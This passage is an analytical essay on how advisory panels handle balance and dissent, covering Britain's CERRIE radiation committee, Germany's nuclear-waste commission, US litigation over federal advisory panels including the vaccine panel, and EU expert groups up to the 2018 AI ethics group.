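The Committee Examining Radiation Risks of Internal Emitters (CERRIE) studied the risks from radioactive substances that people breathe in or swallow. Regulators estimate these risks largely from data on the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who received gamma rays from outside the body. Critics thought this a poor guide to the effects of a particle lodged in tissue, which can irradiate a few cells heavily and miss the rest. According to *Minority Report of CERRIE*, a leaflet from the Low Level Radiation Campaign, a British group, official models underestimate the danger by a factor of at least 100 and possibly 1,000.

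Meacher explained his choice of members in his foreword to *CERRIE Minority Report 2004*, by Bramhall, Busby and Dorfman. Talks with scientists on both sides had persuaded him that the standard model was unlikely to be reliable for people who take in radioactivity over many years. He therefore wanted a committee "with all opposing views fully represented", and he knew of no earlier one in science. He had consulted the Committee on Medical Aspects of Radiation in the Environment (COMARE), the government's standing advisers on radiation and health, but according to COMARE's *Ninth Report* (2004) ministers directed the membership and did not advertise the posts.

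| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Campaign groups | Richard Bramhall (Low Level Radiation Campaign), Chris Busby (Green Audit), Pete Roche (Greenpeace UK) |
| Nuclear industry | Richard Wakeford (British Nuclear Fuels) |
| National Radiological Protection Board | Roger Cox, John Harrison, Colin Muirhead |
| Universities and research institutes | Dudley Goodhead (chair), Philip Day, Sarah Darby, Jack Simmons, Eric Wright |

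Meacher had doubts about the official model, but he did not pack the committee with people who shared them. Campaigners held three of the 12 seats, the same number as the protection board, which advised the government on radiation.

According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, everyone expected the committee to examine hypotheses that two of the campaigners, Bramhall and Busby, had put forward over the previous decade. The two men therefore helped to judge their own ideas, while Wakeford helped to judge the effects of his employer's discharges from the Sellafield reprocessing plant. IARC would probably have barred all three from the evaluation.

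The members met under the Chatham House Rule, which let them repeat outside what they had heard but not who had said it. The rule was meant to make it easier for them to change their minds. COMARE's chairman, Bryn Bridges, attended every meeting as an observer and noted that the members with the most extreme views did not change their minds.

### What the members agreed on

The committee agreed on more than its reputation suggests. All the members thought scientists had paid too little attention to the uncertainty in estimates of internal dose. The true dose might be two or three times higher or lower than the central estimate where the data were good, and more than ten times higher or lower where they were poor. The members also accepted that some newly discovered effects were real, such as the damage that can appear in cells that radiation missed when it hit their neighbours.

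The committee's members disagreed about what these effects meant for public health. Almost half thought that the new biology had immediate implications for safety standards and that the government should consider taking precautions. The others wanted firmer evidence first. Only two of the 12 members eventually dissented, so several who signed the final report must have been worried too.

Only Bramhall and Busby thought that official models were wrong by very large factors. They argued that artificial radioactive substances were more dangerous as a class than natural ones, because living things had evolved alongside the natural ones. Busby also had a "second event" theory about strontium-90, which decays in two steps. He proposed that the first particle makes a cell unusually sensitive and that a second hit soon afterwards causes far more mutations. The committee paid Barrie Lambert, a radiation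 expert at a London hospital, to review the experiments. Lambert could not exclude the effect completely but found that most of the evidence was against it, and the other ten members rejected the theory.

COMARE then commissioned a further test, in which Mark Little and Monty Charles, from the universities of London and Birmingham, compared cancer among people who had taken in radioactive material with cancer among the atomic bomb survivors. They studied plutonium workers at Sellafield, workers at the Soviet Mayak plant and villagers along the Techa River, which Mayak had polluted. For leukaemia, the central estimates of risk ranged from 0.3 to 4.8 times that of the survivors, and the highest upper limit was 14.3, for the Sellafield workers. COMARE concluded that the Mayak and Techa results ruled out an error of several hundredfold. The comparison is rough because the doses for two of the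 groups mixed internal and external radiation, but the upper limits are far below 100.

### The statement that the committee left out

Bramhall and Busby asked to put a dissenting statement in the final report, and the committee agreed. Nuclear Engineering International described three months of negotiation over the wording, which deteriorated until the dissenters told the others to accept their latest draft or nothing. It also cited a Times report that lawyers for the environment department had written to all 12 members, warning that they could be sued for defamation if the statement appeared.

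The committee left out the two dissenters' minority report. It said that the drafts did not adequately explain why the two disagreed, that scientists had a professional duty not to help publish factual errors, and that some members did not want to expose their employers to legal liability. Marion Hill, who worked for the committee's secretariat, resigned, alleging that Goodhead and a colleague were excluding her from the work and that this could bias it. Another member of the secretariat, Paul Dorfman, wrote the minority report with the two dissenters, according to the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor (2004).

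The campaigners say the minority report came out in September 2004. On 20 October, according to Hansard, the committee published the report the minority objected to. New Scientist had already obtained a leaked copy, and Bramhall and Busby had written to the magazine as members of the committee, calling its account of the risk a "massive understatement".

The Low Level Radiation Campaign blames the split on "last minute intimidation by Government lawyers". COMARE blames the two men, saying they had agreed to the main report, then wrote a long text of their own when they should have added their reasons point by point. The lawyers' letters probably mattered, since the committee itself mentioned liability. But the committee also objected to the quality of the drafts, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

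The dissenters had a better case on procedure than on science. They said the committee was also supposed to explain its disagreements and suggest ways to resolve them. The published remit does not mention this, but COMARE confirms that both Meacher and COMARE's chairman had asked the members to explain very clearly why they disagreed, and concedes that the final report does not always do so. Meacher had left the government in July 2003 and could no longer enforce his instructions. He spoke at the launch of the minority report and called it "criminally irresponsible" to keep evidence from public debate.

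### Advice from a committee without opponents

COMARE thought that CERRIE had worked very well for airing controversial issues but had failed to produce a consensus. It preferred an earlier exercise on radiation doses for the Food Standards Agency, which had taken less time and money. In that exercise, people from the nuclear industry and environmental groups only had to set out where they disagreed and what research might help. COMARE was not a neutral judge, since Bridges had run the earlier exercise himself, and half of CERRIE's funding came from a health department research budget that COMARE wanted to protect. Still, CERRIE broke down when its members had to approve each other's sentences, and people who only list their disagreements do not have to do that.

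The critics also had no seat on COMARE, which wrote the final advice to ministers. Its members came from universities and hospitals, and it described itself as "completely independent of pressure groups or business". However, one member listed a consultancy for the UK Atomic Energy Authority in its register of interests as a non-personal interest, meaning that the money went to a department and not to the member. Wright belonged to both committees and to the small group that followed CERRIE's work for COMARE. Meacher's balance therefore applied only to CERRIE, which reviewed the evidence, and not to the more conventional panel that interpreted it.

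### Reserved seats in Germany

Germany's parliament reserved seats for opponents by law. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it voted to end nuclear power by the end of 2022, and in 2013 it passed a law on how to find a site for the most dangerous nuclear waste. The law created the Kommission Lagerung hoch radioaktiver Abfallstoffe, a commission of 32 members and two chairs, to propose criteria for the site and review the law. The two chambers of parliament elected the members. The commission's *Entwurf des Berichtsteils zu Teil A* (2016), a draft chapter of its report, gives the distribution of seats.

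| Group | Seats | Vote on the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 8 | Yes |
| Environmental associations, churches, unions and industry | 8 | Yes |
| Members of the Bundestag, the lower house | 8 | No |
| Representatives of the federal states | 8 | No |
| Chairs | 2 | No |

Environmental associations had two of the eight seats for social groups, and churches, unions and industry shared the other six. Parliament filled the two environmental seats in a separate, later vote. The eight scientists included two lawyers and a philosopher of technology.

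Politicians could speak but not vote on the final report, so the parties that had written the law could not approve their own work. The commission needed 11 of its 16 voting members, a two-thirds majority, to adopt the report. Six opponents could have blocked it, but the two environmental members could not have done so even with the support of both church representatives or both union representatives.

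The commission's own rules also let any six of its 32 members force it to commission an outside study or hold a hearing. It met in public, broadcast its sessions, and let people from existing nuclear sites join one of its working groups as permanent guests who could speak.

Members with staff also had an advantage. Politicians and company representatives could send employees to the working groups in their place, while unpaid members without staff had to attend everything themselves. The commission discussed this problem several times and raised it with the parliamentary administration in 2015, but nobody found a solution for members who served as individuals.

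### Why most opponents stayed away

Much of the German anti-nuclear movement had formed around Gorleben, a salt dome in Lower Saxony that governments had favoured as a waste site for about 40 years. In *Stellungnahme der Bürgerinitiative Umweltschutz Lüchow-Dannenberg e.V* (2017), a statement to a parliamentary hearing, Martin Donat explained why the local citizens' group he chaired had refused to join the commission. The campaigners had asked for a broad public debate on every kind of waste and every method of storage, prepared by a commission with equal numbers from both sides. Parliament instead passed a law that covered only the most radioactive waste and only burial in a mine, and added the commission at the last minute under pressure from Lower Saxony. Donat thought it absurd to seek consensus for a law parliament had already passed, and he did not believe the commission could still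 reach an open result.

Hubertus Zdebel, a Left party member of the Bundestag who sat on the commission without a vote, made a similar complaint. According to Zdebel (2016), the majority in parliament had rejected a demand to let environmental associations and citizens' groups take part on equal terms.

The movement had other objections to the law. *Außer Spesen nichts gewesen*, a joint response to the final report by groups from the anti-nuclear movement, lists five demands that politicians and the commission refused, including an end to the Gorleben project and an honest account of past mistakes. Parliament would also choose the site by statute, which would leave opponents little chance to sue. In a text published by the anti-nuclear organisation .ausgestrahlt, critics of the commission argue that lawsuits had stopped almost all the wrong decisions of the past. A group that took part in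 the procedure might therefore have helped to legitimise a decision that it could no longer challenge in court.

The demand for equal numbers was in effect a demand for a veto. If critics had held half of the 16 votes, no report could have passed without support from some of them. Donat says a region should be able to refuse a waste site, because people can only truly agree to something they can also reject. But the government has to put the waste somewhere, and if every region had a veto, the waste might stay where it is. Parliament offered nothing close to equal numbers, and the groups that refused to join had reason to think they would mostly be lending the commission their reputation.

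### The association that joined

BUND, one of Germany's large environmental associations, took one of the two seats and sent its deputy chairman, Klaus Brunsmeier. He co-chaired the working group that reviewed the 2013 law, the boycotters' main objection, and the chance to review it is the most likely reason BUND accepted. The government agreed to some changes before the commission finished its work. The commission asked for a general rule to protect all possible sites from other uses, so that parliament could drop a special rule for Gorleben, and the environment minister promised to act quickly.

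The other environmental member was Jörg Sommer of the Deutsche Umweltstiftung, an environmental foundation, but the boycotters did not regard him as a spokesman for their cause. Donat called BUND the only environmental association on the commission that had taken a significant position on nuclear waste beforehand, and Energiewende-Magazin (2016), a magazine critical of nuclear power, also called it the only one familiar with the subject. Parliament could not make the movement accept both of the members it chose. Campaigners had more influence over who joined the World Commission on Dams, because they bargained over names until the list included someone they trusted.

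Some people thought the boycotters were wasting an opportunity. A contributor to Blog der Republik credited the critical groups with turning most Germans against nuclear power and urged them to help find the best solution for the waste. He saw the rule that politicians could not vote as proof that the commission wanted a consensus.

### Fourteen votes to one

The commission voted early on 28 June 2016, after a session of about 13 hours. The Kommission Lagerung hoch radioaktiver Abfallstoffe (2016) announced that fourteen members supported the report and Brunsmeier voted against it. A woman who represented a social group was absent because of another appointment. Sommer must therefore have voted for the report, so the two environmental representatives voted differently.

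The commission voted 14 to one and had prepared to call the result a consensus. The draft chapter, written four months before the vote, already said that the commission had reached a genuine consensus because its report included few, practically no or no dissenting opinions. The drafters had left these three options in brackets to choose from later.

BUND published its dissent on 1 July, according to BUND Naturschutz's *Mehr Sicherheit für das Zwischenlager Gundremmingen* (2016), four days before the commission handed its report to parliament. Zdebel also dissented, a right the law gave even to members without a vote. A third objection came from a scientist, Kudla, and concerned the commission's provisional limit of 100°C for the outside of the heat-emitting waste containers. Kudla (2016) wrote that no scientific publication supported such a limit. He had accepted it as a compromise and asked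 a small working group to state in the report that it was a purely political decision. The group refused, so he wrote a dissent. Only Brunsmeier voted against the report, so Kudla must have voted for it and dissented on this one point.

Donat's group wanted to keep the limit that Kudla thought unfounded. The group feared that parliament would later loosen the limit to favour salt as a storage rock, and therefore Gorleben.

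### Dissent inside a report and outside it

German members did not need their colleagues' approval to dissent, whereas Bramhall and Busby had to negotiate their statement with the ten people it criticised. With a right to dissent, a committee avoids that negotiation, and its members can disagree on smaller points. Kudla could support a report of several hundred pages while objecting to one number in it. The British dissenters eventually withdrew their agreement to the whole report, although they shared many of its conclusions about uncertainty.

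Such a right would not have fully removed the legal problem, because if the British statement really was defamatory, printing it under two names might still have put the publisher at risk. But the committee could have set a length, a deadline and a legal check before anyone had written a draft, when nobody knew who would need them.

By publishing separately, the British dissenters controlled their text and got a former minister to introduce it. Their report also reached the Irish government, whose environment minister told parliament in November 2004 that he had asked Ireland's radiation protection institute to examine it along with the main report (Oireachtas, 2004). But readers of the official report did not see the dissenters' full case beside the majority's reply, and the quarrel drew attention away from the larger group of members who had wanted more precaution. British officials grew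 no more sympathetic. The health agency HPA later wrote that the data did not support claims that scientists had grossly underestimated the risks, and that CERRIE had already dealt with most of these claims.

German critics also published outside the official report. *Atommüll-Kommission am Ende*, .ausgestrahlt's collection of responses to the report, includes statements from anti-nuclear groups, mediation associations and the council of Lüchow-Dannenberg, the district around Gorleben.

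Donat had stayed away from the commission, but he used its work when parliament considered a bill in March 2017 to amend the 2013 law. He cited BUND's dissent as evidence that German society had not reached agreement, and he complained that the bill fell short of the commission's recommendations. The commission had wanted to ban all exports of highly radioactive waste, but the bill left an exception that might allow the government to send 457 containers abroad. The commission had also wanted the new citizens' oversight body to be able to recommend going back a step in the search, but the bill did not give it that power. The bill still named Gorleben. It barred officials from counting the existing exploration work in the site's favour, but Donat argued that experts who knew Gorleben's geology had already shaped the criteria to keep the site under consideration.

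## Advisory committees in the United States

In the United States, objectors can sue over a panel's membership because the Federal Advisory Committee Act sets rules for most panels that advise federal agencies. Their chances of success depend on which court hears the case and what they ask it to do.

### The balance rule

Before the Federal Advisory Committee Act, industry had long dominated the federal government's environmental panels, and members often gave their advice in confidence, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee System*, an assessment of the law. Congress held hearings on the problem in 1970 and 1971, then passed the Act, which for the first time required agencies to balance their panels' membership.

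A panel must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented on it and the functions it has to perform. Agencies must also guard against inappropriate influence by the official who appoints the members or by any special interest. The Act does not specify which points of view count or how many seats each should have. In the assessment, balance meant broad representation of the parts of society with an interest in the subject. That reading fits the Act's wording, but an agency can reply that a technical panel's function calls mostly for specialists, which fits the wording too.

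### Why courts disagree

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, used the rule in the 1980s to challenge a food safety panel at the Department of Agriculture. Six of the 18 members worked for food companies and six for federal agencies, according to Quimbee's *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee*, a case summary for law students. The remaining six were professors, food researchers and other officials. The trial court dismissed the case because Public Citizen had offered no specific evidence that the panel neglected the group's views.

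Public Citizen lost its appeal in *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* (D.C. Circuit, 1989), but no two of the three judges gave the same reason. Judge Silberman thought the group lacked standing, meaning that it had not suffered the kind of injury that lets someone sue, and that courts could not decide such a claim in any case. Judge Friedman agreed with the trial court about the panel. Judge Edwards dissented in part. In *Public Citizen v. DHHS* (1992), the US District Court for the District of Columbia called the case law a "legal quagmire" that gave trial judges no coherent guidelines.

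Much of the disagreement comes from a second law, the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge agency actions in court. It exempts decisions that Congress has left to an agency's discretion, and courts apply this exemption when they have no meaningful standard for judging the agency's choice. The federal appeals court for the western states applied the exemption to the balance rule in *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade* (2008), where Judge Randy Smith wrote that neither the Advisory Committee Act nor the trade law at issue gave judges a meaningful standard.

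The appeals court that covers Texas had already ruled the other way, holding that judges can decide whether a panel has a fair balance, according to EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia. The plaintiffs, described by Judge Jerry Smith (1999), were Cargill, Morton International, other companies and a coalition of mine owners. They complained about how the federal institute for workplace safety research handled advice. In 2020, a trial court in Washington gave a further reason for allowing judges to decide, that Congress wrote the Act to constrain officials and so probably did not mean to keep judges out.

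An appeals court binds only the trial courts in its own region, so the same complaint may be heard in Houston but not in San Francisco. The 2008 decision is right that the wording doesn't specify whether a food safety panel needs one consumer advocate or four. But agencies usually write down what a particular panel needs when they set it up, and a judge can apply those requirements, as the judge in the vaccine case did, rather than invent a standard.

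### Provisional members at the National Academies

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that advises the government, let outsiders object to a panel's members before the panel begins work. Most of the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to these panels, but Congress requires the Academies to seek balanced membership, publish members' names and take comments on the members.

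The Academies' staff collect suggestions and choose a provisional panel. They publish the names with short biographies and invite public comments. Candidates declare their financial interests and other ties, which the staff review. The members also discuss their backgrounds and possible biases at the start. The Academies then settle the final list, and may drop or add people. Someone with a conflict of interest can stay if the Academies decide the conflict is unavoidable and disclose it publicly.

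A commenter can point out an undeclared interest, as with the cancer agency's lists, and can also argue that the panel lacks a discipline or a point of view. The weakness is that the comments go to the institution that drew up the list. It can seriously consider an objection and still reject it, and the objector cannot appeal within the procedure.

This procedure did not prevent a dispute over the Academies' 2016 study of genetically engineered crops. Campaigners argued that too many members had ties to biotechnology companies and too few were critics of the technology. After the report came out, outside researchers examined the members' patents and research funding and found that several had financial ties to industry, none of which the report had disclosed. The Academies replied that every member had complied with their conflict-of-interest policy, and that the researchers had used their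 own definition of a conflict of interest.

The Academies' conflict-of-interest policy mainly covers current interests that the study could directly affect, so a member might have an industry grant that doesn't count as a conflict. A reader who distrusts the seed companies may still want to know about the grant. Publishing all the relevant ties, and explaining why each did or did not count as a conflict, would have resolved much of the complaint about secrecy, but it would not have satisfied campaigners who wanted different members.

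### Applying for a seat

In negotiated rulemaking, an agency that plans a new regulation may invite the affected interests to draft it together. It publishes a notice that names the interests it has identified and the people it proposes to represent them. Anyone who thinks the list leaves out an interest can apply for a seat or nominate someone else. The agency decides whether the application has merit, and can also choose not to hold the negotiation.

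The members openly represent their groups, so a trade association's lawyer does not have to be neutral. An objector therefore has more to gain by adding a member than by getting one removed. The negotiators usually work by unanimous consent, so any group with a seat can block an agreement, but the agency can still write the regulation without one.

This would be harder to copy on a panel that assesses evidence. Employers and unions can bargain over a rule on workplace dust, but not over how many cancers the dust causes. The panel would also grow with every successful application, and some of the new members might know little about the science. But the notice would be useful for any panel, because it makes the convenor publish a list of the interests it has considered, which outsiders can then correct.

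### The bar on grant holders

Public comment and applications for seats both depend on the convenor wanting to hear from outsiders. A new administration may instead want to change who is eligible. In 2017 the EPA barred scientists who held its research grants from serving on its advisory panels. One argument for such a rule is that researchers who depend on an agency for money may hesitate to criticise it. But because the EPA gives grants to people who study pollution, the rule excluded many of the scientists who knew the subject best, and it did not exclude scientists employed by companies.

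The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the directive broke the balance rule, exposed the panels to inappropriate influence and reversed earlier policy without a rational explanation. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the appeals court in Boston revived it in 2020. The court accepted that an agency can strike many different balances, but held that judges could ask whether a panel's balance was fair, given what the panel had to do. The EPA abandoned the bar after also losing a case elsewhere.

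Officials can change a panel without writing such a rule, because whoever appoints the members can generally dismiss them at will. Early in Joe Biden's presidency, the new head of the EPA, Michael Regan, dismissed all seven members of the panel that advises on air quality standards and formed a new one. Atlantic Legal Foundation's *ALF Brief Opposes Exclusion of Industry Scientists From Key EPA Advisory Committee* objected on behalf of industry, citing the balance rule that the scientists had used against the grant-holder bar. Like the scientists, the foundation complained that an incoming administration had shut out a whole class of qualified people.

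### The vaccine panel

Kennedy's dismissal of the vaccine panel in June 2025 was a harder case for a court than the bar on grant holders, because he issued no written rule that a judge could strike down. *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, in The Defender, reports that he cited the 17 members' financial ties to drug companies. The Defender is published by a group that has tried to join the lawsuit. Kennedy also removed representatives of outside organisations, including some medical societies, from the working groups that prepare the panel's votes, and called these organisations special interest groups.

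The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued Kennedy in July 2025 over an order on COVID vaccines, but they did not extend the suit to the panel's membership until November. By then the new members had met twice, voted against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal, and weakened the recommendation for COVID vaccines. In December the panel voted eight to three to let parents decide whether newborns get a hepatitis B vaccine if the mother tests negative for the virus.

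*Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) reproduces the order in which Judge Murphy suspended most of the new members in March 2026. Murphy took his standard for balance from the health department's documents. The panel's charter calls for people who know immunisation practice, use vaccines in clinical work, do research on them or assess their safety and efficacy. Under a separate plan, officials should consider a mix of specialities, from paediatrics and nursing to consumer issues, and look widely for candidates. Murphy used the plan as evidence of what the department had thought a fair balance required, and did not need to treat it as binding.

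His method answers the objection that the Act provides no standard, at least for a panel with a detailed charter, but it also gives officials a reason to write vaguer charters. In December 2025 the government removed a regulation that had required agencies to prepare balance plans when they set up or renewed panels. The vaccine panel still had its plan, but judges in future cases may have less to rely on.

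Murphy then compared each member's background with the charter. He could find only two papers on vaccines by Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management, both published in 2025. Robert Malone had done early research on mRNA technology in the 1980s and 1990s, which Murphy thought too long ago to count as the expertise the panel now needed. Kennedy had appointed two members after the medical groups filed their motion, so Murphy assumed they were qualified and they kept their seats.

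Levi told The Defender he was puzzled that a judge felt able to assess the members' qualifications. The criticism has some force, because deciding whether two papers amount to expertise is a matter of judgement. But the government gave Murphy little evidence of their qualifications, relying on the short biographies on the panel's website. Siri, a lawyer who supports the new appointees, complains in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the Justice Department could have submitted their CVs and didn't. He suspects it of not really trying to win.

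The department had also bypassed the panel. In January 2026 the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reduced the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccines from 17 to 11, on the advice of three other health officials. Murphy suspended this change too. He concluded that the director must at least consider the panel's recommendations first, because several laws tie insurance cover and other benefits to them. Without that requirement, an official could keep a balanced panel and ignore its advice.

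### The appeal

The government appealed in late April, challenging only the suspension of the 13 members (US District Court for the District of Massachusetts, *Defendants Notice of Appeal* (2026)). The January changes and the new panel's votes therefore remain suspended whatever the appeals court decides. In the summer, the government renewed its request to pause the rest of the case until the appeal is over (*Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Reply* (2026)).

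Woodward and Zorn argue in the government's filing that a panel's make-up injures nobody, and that any harm from a recommendation comes from the CDC director's decision to adopt it. They also argue that the Administrative Procedure Act covers only "final agency action", and that appointments do not qualify. They say the grant-holder bar was different because a single written directive excluded a class of scientists, whereas Kennedy made separate choices over seven months. They warn that judges could use Murphy's order as a template for vetting advisory appointments across the government.

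The warning deserves attention, since Murphy's review did resemble a second confirmation of each member. But under the distinction they draw, officials would be better off giving no reasons. An agency could lose in court for announcing a policy of excluding a group, but not for quietly dismissing the same people and appointing their opponents.

The appeals court heard the case in Boston on 6 October 2026. *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*, by Malone and Malone, quotes from the hearing, though Robert Malone is one of the suspended members and wants the order overturned. Judge William Kayatta asked the medical groups' lawyer, Andrew Pincus, whether the groups would still suffer an injury if the suspended members met and adopted exactly the recommendation the groups wanted. Pincus said yes, because the panel would still be unbalanced. Chief Judge Barron pressed him on the same point, asking, "Well,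 it may not make any sense, but who's it hurt?"

Barron doubted the remedy mainly because the provision Murphy used lets a court postpone the date an agency's action takes effect, and the appointments had already taken effect. Pincus conceded the difficulty and suggested other sources of authority. The judges' questions suggest that Murphy's remedy is more likely to be overturned than his finding about balance. But if they decide that the medical groups have no standing, the finding about balance will not help the groups.

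The court had not ruled by mid-November. Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a newsletter critical of the court order, reports that the CDC invited nominations for new members on 30 October. The panel had by then cancelled three meetings, and the next is due from 24 to 26 February 2027. Siri disputes the government's claim that the lawsuit blocks new appointments, saying the department could have named a new panel at any time. He is right about the order, which suspends 13 people but does not forbid Kennedy to replace them. Murphy also refused to assume that the department was unable to choose a lawful panel.

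The delay affects insurance coverage. Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine won approval in August 2026 for people aged 50 and over, but because the panel has not recommended it, private insurers do not have to cover it. Medicare does cover it, so the gap mainly affects people under 65, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*.

Other lawsuits are still open. The attorneys general of 14 states sued over the vaccine changes in February, and New York joined them shortly before the October hearing, according to The Defender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*. The Defender's parent group, Children's Health Defense, has sued the American Academy of Pediatrics, accusing it of fraud over the safety of childhood vaccines. The Defender also says that the Academy takes money from vaccine manufacturers. Any such payments do not affect whether Kennedy followed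 the law, but the claim allows his supporters to describe the Academy's lawsuit as one interest group's attempt to control the panel.

### Whether objectors have a veto

Campaigners can comment on provisional members of an Academies panel but cannot veto them, so the Academies can confirm a member even when an objection is factually correct. The comment may still matter later, because it puts the objection on record and makes it harder for the Academies to claim that nobody raised it.

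A lawsuit can come much closer to a veto. The medical groups stopped 13 people from serving, which no campaigner against the dams commission or the crops study managed. But they had to show that they were likely to win on a legal rule, whereas the holder of a true veto needs no reason. They also got no say over the replacements. Murphy declined to "select-by-veto" a different panel, saying that striking a balance is the agency's job. Kennedy could appoint 13 new people who share his views, provided they have the expertise that the charter requires, and the groups would have to start a new challenge.

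Lawsuits are also slow. The new members held three rounds of votes in the nine months between the dismissals and Murphy's order. Murphy could suspend those votes because they had legal effects. A court would find it much harder to undo the influence of a panel that only publishes an assessment, since people would already have read it.

Once a court has suspended a panel, the side that prefers existing policy loses little by waiting. When the government asked for a faster appeal in June, the medical groups called its arguments a "red herring" and said the government had stalled for months (Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*). The older childhood vaccine schedule, which the groups had sued to restore, stayed in force in the meantime.

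## The European Commission's expert groups

The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, takes advice from about 660 expert groups and 460 sub-groups, by its own count. In the 2010s campaigners accused companies of dominating these groups. They persuaded the European Parliament to hold back the groups' funding, whereas the American medical societies took a similar complaint about the vaccine panel to court.

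### Five types of member

The current rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30.5.2016 establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation* (2016), divide expert group members into five types.

| Type | Who the member is | Whom the member speaks for |
|---|---|---|
| A | An individual serving in a personal capacity | Nobody; must act independently and in the public interest |
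| B | An individual | An interest that several stakeholder organisations share |
| C | An organisation, such as a company, trade union, campaign group, university or law firm | Itself, through a representative it nominates |
| D | A national, regional or local authority in a member state | Itself, through a public employee |
| E | Another public body, such as an EU agency, an international organisation or a non-EU government | Itself, through a public employee |

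Only type A members have to declare their interests, because the others openly represent someone. Type B and C members must instead appear in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbyists. If a type B member works for an organisation, that organisation has to register. The Commission may refuse the person a company or campaign group nominates, but it must give reasons and ask for someone else.

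Officials in the unit that runs the group check the declarations of type A applicants. If they find a conflict of interest, they can reject the applicant, bar them from some of the work, such as drafting or voting, or appoint them as type B after consulting the stakeholders concerned. At the cancer agency IARC, a scientist with a conflict of interest has no say in the verdict, but at the Commission a toxicologist on a company retainer might be appointed as type B and keep her vote. Readers of the advice would then know which interest she represented, although she might have influenced it as much as a type A member would.

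The Commission fills the type A, B and C seats through public calls that stay open for at least four weeks, unless it decides that a case is too urgent. Its departments must aim, "as far as possible", for a balance of know-how and interests, taking into account who applied. Like the American balance rule, this reserves no seats for any interest, and officials can justify an imbalance by saying that few campaigners applied. Members who lose a vote may attach their reasons to the group's opinion.

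### Counting the companies' seats

Several of these rules respond to complaints from the Alliance for Lobbying Transparency and Ethics Regulation (ALTER-EU), a coalition of campaign groups. ALTER-EU's *Parliament freezes problematic expert groups budget for second time in four years* (2014) describes eight years of work on the subject. In 2013 the coalition examined the groups the Commission had created since September 2012 and found that corporate interests held more seats than all other stakeholders combined.

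Julian Schwartzkopff, then a doctoral student at the European University Institute, examined every group with stakeholder members as of December 2013 and sorted those members by the categories of the Transparency Register. Business interests held almost 70 percent of the interest groups' seats, and trade unions held 9 percent. The business share was 80 percent in the climate department and 88 percent in the energy department, the two responsible for the EU's 2030 climate targets, and 98 percent in taxation and customs.

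These percentages cover only members who represented an interest, so companies made up a smaller share of any group that also included national officials. The business category includes law firms and consultancies, and the figures do not show who had applied. A share of 98 percent is hard to defend across a whole department that also deals with taxation, since many people outside business pay taxes, although a group on customs forms would naturally consist mostly of traders.

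The campaigners also objected to lobbyists who sat in a personal capacity, as if they spoke for nobody.

### The Parliament holds back the money

The Parliament has a say over the Commission's budget, and it first froze the groups' funds in 2011. According to ALTER-EU, the Commission began to act only after members of the Parliament rejected its claims of progress. They released the money in September 2012 and warned that they would freeze it again if the groups did not improve.

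In September 2014 seven members from four political groups proposed to withhold almost €4 million that the 2015 budget set aside for the groups' expenses. Trade unions, environmental groups and transparency campaigners wrote to members in support, and the Parliament adopted the amendment on 22 October. It set four conditions for releasing the money:

- The Commission had to stop appointing lobbyists in a personal capacity and adopt a proper conflict-of-interest policy.
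- It had to recruit through open calls, with common criteria to ensure balance among stakeholders.
- It had to make the groups' membership and work fully transparent.
- It had to review its rules in 2015, after an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The campaigners could not reject candidates for the groups, and a walkout would have left companies with an even larger share of the seats. But they had evidence, and allies in the European Parliament who controlled the budget. American congressmen also tried to use funding as leverage when they threatened IARC's budget over its glyphosate verdict. The members of the Parliament, however, set conditions on the procedure and did not ask the Commission to remove anyone or withdraw any advice, which probably made it easier for left and right to vote together.

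A budget freeze affects balanced groups as well as lopsided ones, and it cannot ensure that a particular seat goes to a trade unionist. A long freeze might also have hurt small campaign groups more than large companies, which can more easily pay for their own travel to Brussels. The amendment still had to get through negotiations with the Commission and the member states.

The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, opened her inquiry in May 2014, and the Commission issued its new rules two years later. The campaigners got public calls, published declarations of interests and fuller minutes, but not a firm rule on balance. In *How to improve troubled 'Expert Groups'* (2016), the ALTER-EU coalition and three other organisations had proposed balancing economic and non-economic interests across all the type B and C seats in a group. The Commission promised only to aim for balance. Two days after the Commission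 adopted the rules, Corporate Europe Observatory complained in *The Commission's new rules on Expert Groups* (2016) that they "leave big business unchallenged in dominating the groups".

The European Ombudsman was much happier with the rules than the campaigners were. When she closed her inquiry in November 2017, she found them largely in line with her suggestions and the new system more robust and transparent. A committee of the Parliament also welcomed the rules, according to the legislative tracker Parltrack, and asked for a report by June 2017 on how they were working. The Ombudsman's two formal recommendations were about letting the public follow the groups' discussions, where the Commission had made progress, while the campaigners cared more about who held the seats.

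It is unclear how much the freeze contributed. ALTER-EU called the first freeze the only instrument that had forced the Commission to review its groups, but by 2016 the Commission was also answering to the Ombudsman. Corporate Europe Observatory, whose staff had led ALTER-EU's work on expert groups, credited the two improvements it liked to the previous Commission.

### The 2018 expert group on AI

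In 2018 the Commission set up a high-level expert group on AI with 52 members, many of them from industry, and asked it to write ethics guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group who became one of its best-known critics, complained in the press in 2019 that industry representatives had pressed to remove the guidelines' "red lines", meaning uses of AI that the guidelines would have ruled out.

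Metzinger lost that argument, and other members may remember it differently. But his complaint shows the limits of the 2016 reform. The Commission could publish a call, collect declarations and label every member correctly, and still appoint a group with enough company representatives to soften the text. There was also a case for including companies, because the guidelines were voluntary and developers were more likely to follow advice that some of them had helped to write.

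### Barring the developers

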